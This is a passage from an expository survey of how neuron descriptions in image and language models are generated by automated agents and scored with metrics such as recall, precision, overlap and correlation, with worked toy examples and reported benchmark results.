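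SAIA also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues checked five such findings on real photographs and report that all of them held up. The direction of the difference was indeed always the same, but its size wasn't:

| Concept | Generated images, attribute present / absent | Real photographs, attribute present / absent |
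|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

For wine glasses, the difference shrinks from 0.06 on generated images to 0.01 on real photographs, which is too small to mean much unless we know how many photographs were used. For both YOLOv8 concepts, the difference is much larger on real photographs. Generated images therefore seem better for discovering a dependence than for measuring its size.

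*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach that does not edit images during the search. A small language model proposes a concept, a generator draws five images of it, and the program records the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general concept, the program keeps the concept with the highest average. For one neuron, this replaced "pool table" with "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly.

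The highest average activation can't reliably separate companion concepts. For the ball unit, "a ball" would average 10.1 and "a dog with a ball" 9.8. With five images per label and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of that difference is about 0.95, so either label could have the higher average. Zaigrajew and colleagues also test labels by having a generative model remove the named concept from an image and measuring how far the activation drops. For "a dog with a ball", an analyst would have to remove the dog and the ball separately.

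Agents are affordable to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA, running on the newer GPT-4o, cost about $65 for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. These totals include second attempts for neurons that had received no description, roughly 10 in the ResNet-50 and 20 in the transformer. Li and colleagues estimate that a full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3 and that each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, though most runs end before the tenth round. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent with smaller vision-language models that run locally, and asks for a conclusion after 25 rounds.

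Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it can favor evidence for its own hypothesis and draw conclusions from very few images. A supervisor can sort the images an agent used into the four groups and check whether any group is missing. SAIA's self-test, for example, puts the target object in all 20 images and varies only the attribute. For a hidden unit labeled "teachers", it would compare teachers in classrooms with teachers elsewhere but leave out empty classrooms, the group most likely to show that the label is wrong.

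## Scoring a description for missing and for surplus inputs

Scoring a description requires knowing how strongly each image in a collection activates the unit and whether the image shows the concept that the description names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all published scores compare only the list of activations $a$ with the list of concept labels $c$.

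### Recall, precision and overlap

The simplest scores treat each image as either activating the unit or not. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate it and $C$ the set of images that show the concept. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and it is low if the description misses inputs that activate the unit. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, and it is low if the description covers inputs that don't. Overlap, which most papers call intersection over union (IoU), is low in either case.

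The example for the cat-and-car unit uses 10,000 images with 100 cats and 400 cars. The example for the ball unit uses the earlier collection of 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a ball, 9,900 show a dog and 900 show both.

| Unit | Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | "cat face" | 100/500 = 0.2 | 100/100 = 1 | 100/500 = 0.2 |
| Cats and cars | "car front" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
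| Cats and cars | "cat face or car front" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balls | "dog" | 900/1,000 = 0.9 | 900/9,900 ≈ 0.09 | 900/10,000 = 0.09 |
| Balls | "dog with a ball" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Balls | "ball" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Cat face" has perfect precision and "dog" has high recall, so a bad description can score well on either measure alone. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean. F1 equals $2 \cdot \text{overlap}/(1 + \text{overlap})$, which increases with overlap, so F1 and overlap always rank descriptions in the same order.

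Some papers swap the names of recall and precision. The definitions above treat the description as a prediction of what the unit will do. These papers instead treat the unit as a detector for the concept, so "precision" means the share of activating images that show the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, uses the words in this sense. The meaning of a precision of 0.2 for "cat face" therefore depends on which definition a paper uses. Overlap and F1 are the same under both.

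The scores also depend on the threshold for counting an image as active. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed top share of images, ranked by activation, as active, and they set this share at 0.5% for hidden units. For the cat-and-car unit, even the top 1% contains only cats, so "cat face" would get a 1 on all three scores. The values in the table are for a share of 5%.

The Pearson correlation avoids the threshold by using the activations themselves:

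$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. For the cat-and-car unit, the correlation is 0.52 for "cat face", 0.84 for "car front" and 0.995 for both together. For the ball unit, the correlation is 0.27 for "dog".

### Ratings of top images

The most common human evaluation shows people a unit's top images and asks whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. For the cat-and-car unit, the top images all show cats, so "cat face" gets a recall of 1 instead of 0.2. For the ball unit, "dog" gets 0.9 on average, and the raters never see the 9,000 dogs that don't activate the unit. This evaluation therefore can't detect the missing facet, and it gives the co-occurring concept a high score. Vague descriptions also score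 well, since "animal" fits every image that "dog" fits.

Top images also account for very little of what a unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the network's performance. On average, a channel's top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of its effect, and its top 100 accounted for 1.522%.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

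Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests to find out which metrics notice each kind of error. Both start from the correct concept labels for a unit and spoil them in a known way:

1. In the *missing-labels test*, delete each positive label with a probability of one half. The description is now too specific.
2. In the *extra-labels test*, add positive labels to randomly chosen other inputs until there are about twice as many. The description is now too generic.

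The score should drop in both tests. A drop counts if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if the score drops for more than 90% of units in each test. The tests covered eight sets of units from image and language models, plus simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and were active on between 0.01% and 50% of inputs. For output units the correct concept was known, and for hidden units the researchers used the class label with the highest overlap. A good metric must pass both tests, but passing doesn't prove that a metric is good, which is also true of the randomization tests for saliency maps that inspired them.

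The table gives the share of real units whose score dropped, averaged over the eight sets, for 12 of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely activations follow the labels | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | The same, without subtracting the means | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | 96% | 99% |
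| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision | 94% | 100% |
| Overlap | Images with both, out of images with either | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | Activating images that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | How often an activating image has a higher concept label than an inactive one | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample that is half top images | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | Images with the concept that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
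| Inverse AUC | How often an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | Images where label and activation agree | 24% | 70% |

Only the first five of the eleven metrics pass both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests. Balanced accuracy fails the extra-labels test, and its inverse fails the missing-labels test. Two versions of Spearman correlation also fail, and the results for inverse AUPRC and a score from information theory are inconclusive.

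The five measures differ in ways the averages don't show. On the output units of one scene classifier, deleting labels lowered F1 and overlap for only 57% of units and AUPRC for 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in every set. However, cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. In one experiment, adding 1 lowered its ability to pick out correct descriptions from 0.90 to 0.04, according to the paper's table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01). Correlation was unaffected, and it also did best on average in a separate comparison on units with known concepts. It therefore seems the best default, with recall and precision reported alongside it to show which kind of error lowers the score.

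### Why recall, AUC and top-and-random sampling fail

If a unit is active on exactly the 1,000 photographs of balls, and 1,000 of the other 99,000 photographs are wrongly labeled as balls, precision and overlap fall to 0.5. Recall stays at 1 no matter how many wrong labels are added, because every photograph that activates the unit still has the label.

Adding surplus labels hardly changes AUC. With yes-or-no labels, AUC is the average of the share of activating images that have the label and the share of inactive images that don't. The extra labels affect only 1,000 of the 99,000 inactive photographs, so AUC falls from 1 to 0.995. The rarer the concept, the smaller the drop. Oikarinen and colleagues identify such imbalance as the main reason that metrics fail their tests. It is a serious problem for sparse autoencoder features, many of which are active very rarely. For the toy ball unit,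 "dog" has an AUC of about 0.90 despite a precision of 0.09.

Top-and-random sampling reduces the amount of labeling by drawing half the sample from the top images and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. For the ball unit, the top 25 include 22.5 dogs on average, all with a ball, while the random 25 include about 2.5 dogs. In this sample, "dog" has a precision of about 0.91 and a correlation of about 0.81, compared with 0.09 and 0.27 in the whole collection, because the sample includes very few of the 9,000 dogs without a ball.

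Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same problem in GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 descriptions with a top-and-random score of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For surplus inputs, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For missing inputs, they searched a large body of text for inputs that activated the neuron, then checked whether they fit the description.

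Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to a sentence containing "Thursday" but did respond to one about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues explain the high original scores using the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is about 0.5%, so the error almost never shows up.

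A high score can hide the fact that a neuron responds to several kinds of input. In *DUNE* (2026), a neuron in a small Gemma 3 language model responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet its description got an automated score of 0.93.

### Matching the tests to the two failures

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real errors in descriptions resemble the errors in one of their two tests. They treat a polysemantic unit as one that responds to "A or B". A description that names only A is too specific, so its labels are the correct ones with some missing. In a spurious correlation, the top images all share a concept, but other images with that concept don't activate the unit. A description that names the concept is too generic, so its labels are the correct ones plus some extras. The description "bird" is also too generic for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

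"Cat face" fits this scheme exactly, but "dog" fits it only roughly. Surplus inputs are by far the larger error for "dog", but it also misses the 100 balls without a dog.

Random deletion is an easier test than a real missing facet, though. Random deletion removes labels from cats and cars alike, so some of the errors are among the top images, where any sample will include them. The description "cat face" covers the cats but leaves out all the cars. A top-and-random sample then has 25 cats at the top, and the chance that its random half contains no car is $0.96^{25}$, about 36%. Top-and-random sampling can therefore miss a weak facet even though it did fairly well on the missing-labels test.

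The researchers repeated the tests with real categories, replacing a class with a broader or narrower one from a dictionary of concepts. The same five metrics passed, although the percentages for some of the others changed considerably. This makes the results more convincing, but activation for a narrower category, such as one kind of dog, may still not differ from activation for the rest of its class.

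### Why generated images favor narrow descriptions

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores a description without labeled photographs, using two measures. The first, inverse AUC, is the share of pairs in which a generated picture of the concept has a higher activation than an ordinary control photograph. Ferrando and colleagues later applied this measure to steering. The second is the difference in mean activation between the generated pictures and the controls, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

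Nobody checks which control photographs also contain the concept, so their labels are missing. Suppose a unit responds only to cats, and the analyst adds 50 generated cats to control photographs that include 100 real ones. Counting only the generated pictures as cats gives "cat face" a recall of 50/150, or 0.33, although the description is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that such evaluations therefore need metrics that missing labels don't affect. But these metrics also can't penalize a description for leaving out a facet.

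They can even prefer the incomplete description. For the cat-and-car unit, with the 10,000 images as controls, the scores are:

| Generated pictures | Share of pairs won | Scaled activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.99 | 5.2 |
| Half cats, half cars | 0.97 | 4.7 |

The complete description scores lower because cars activate the unit less than cats do. For the ball unit, "a dog with a ball" scores as well as "a ball". "Dog" correctly scores badly, provided the generator doesn't add balls. So generated pictures are useful for finding surplus inputs, which is the purpose of the controlled images described earlier, but they are little help in finding missing ones.

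Kopf and colleagues checked their method on output units of four networks. The average share of pairs won was 0.98 to 0.99 for true class names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. This shows that the method can distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, which is much easier than distinguishing a complete description from a narrow one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each language model feature several descriptions, which should help with missing facets, but it uses the same two scores and checks them only against random sentences and random descriptions. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used the two scores in 2026 to evaluate their descriptions of neurons.

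Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing images, then combining them in an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did with text. Alternatively, a second model could label every image, including the controls.

### Scoring with fewer labels

A full evaluation needs a label for every image, which is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025, also titled *Beyond Top Activations*) estimates that evaluating one description costs about $600 if three people label each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Having two people label 90 images reduced the cost to $0.72.

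Their method, importance sampling, picks images likely to matter for the correlation, mainly those that activate the unit and seem to contain the concept. It then weights each image by $p/q$, where $p$ is its probability of being picked under uniform sampling and $q$ is its actual probability. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling usually omits this correction.

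We can use the same idea to compute scores from the earlier samples from activation bands. For the cat-and-car unit, all nine photographs from the top band show a cat and none of the nine from the next band do. Without weights, recall would be 9/18, or 0.5. But the bands contain 1,000 and 4,000 photographs, so the weighted estimate is $1{,}000/5{,}000 = 0.2$, which is correct. Precision is harder to estimate this way, because if just one of the nine photographs with zero activation showed a cat, it would represent more than 10,000 of the 95,000 photographs in that band, and precision would fall from 1 to about 0.09. Selecting photographs by content is a better way to estimate precision.

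Labeling errors distort the scores most when the concept is rare. The raters in this study were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a single rater would correctly label 87 of the 100 cats among the 10,000 images, but would also mislabel about 1,287 of the other images as cats. The measured precision of "cat face" would be about 0.10 instead of 1. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present, either 1% for every image or an estimate from an image-and-text model.

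They used this procedure to compare five description methods on 200 units from two image classifiers. The best method's average correlations were between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the network and the prior, and MAIA's were between 0.09 and 0.15. Even "cat face" gets 0.52 on the toy unit. Rater errors lower these numbers, and real activations vary within a concept, so a value near 1 isn't a realistic target. But the researchers also attribute the low correlations to methods that use only top images and so produce overly specific descriptions. Consistent with this, allowing one method an average of 4.4 concepts per ResNet-50 unit instead of one raised the correlation in their automated scoring from 0.18 to 0.29.

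### What a good score cannot show

A score covers only the images in the collection, so on the animal-shelter photographs "cat face" gets a perfect score on every measure. The analyst should at least compute the score on images that were not used to write the description.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. Suppose the images are labeled by a model that tends to add the label "dog" to images of a ball on grass. "Dog" will then match the ball unit better than it should, and collecting more labels from the same model won't help. A person can check a sample of the labels, especially for images where the description seems to succeed.

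No metric can separate two concepts that always appear together in the collection. Their labels are identical, so every score of the form $s(a, c)$ gives both descriptions the same value, which can be a perfect 1.
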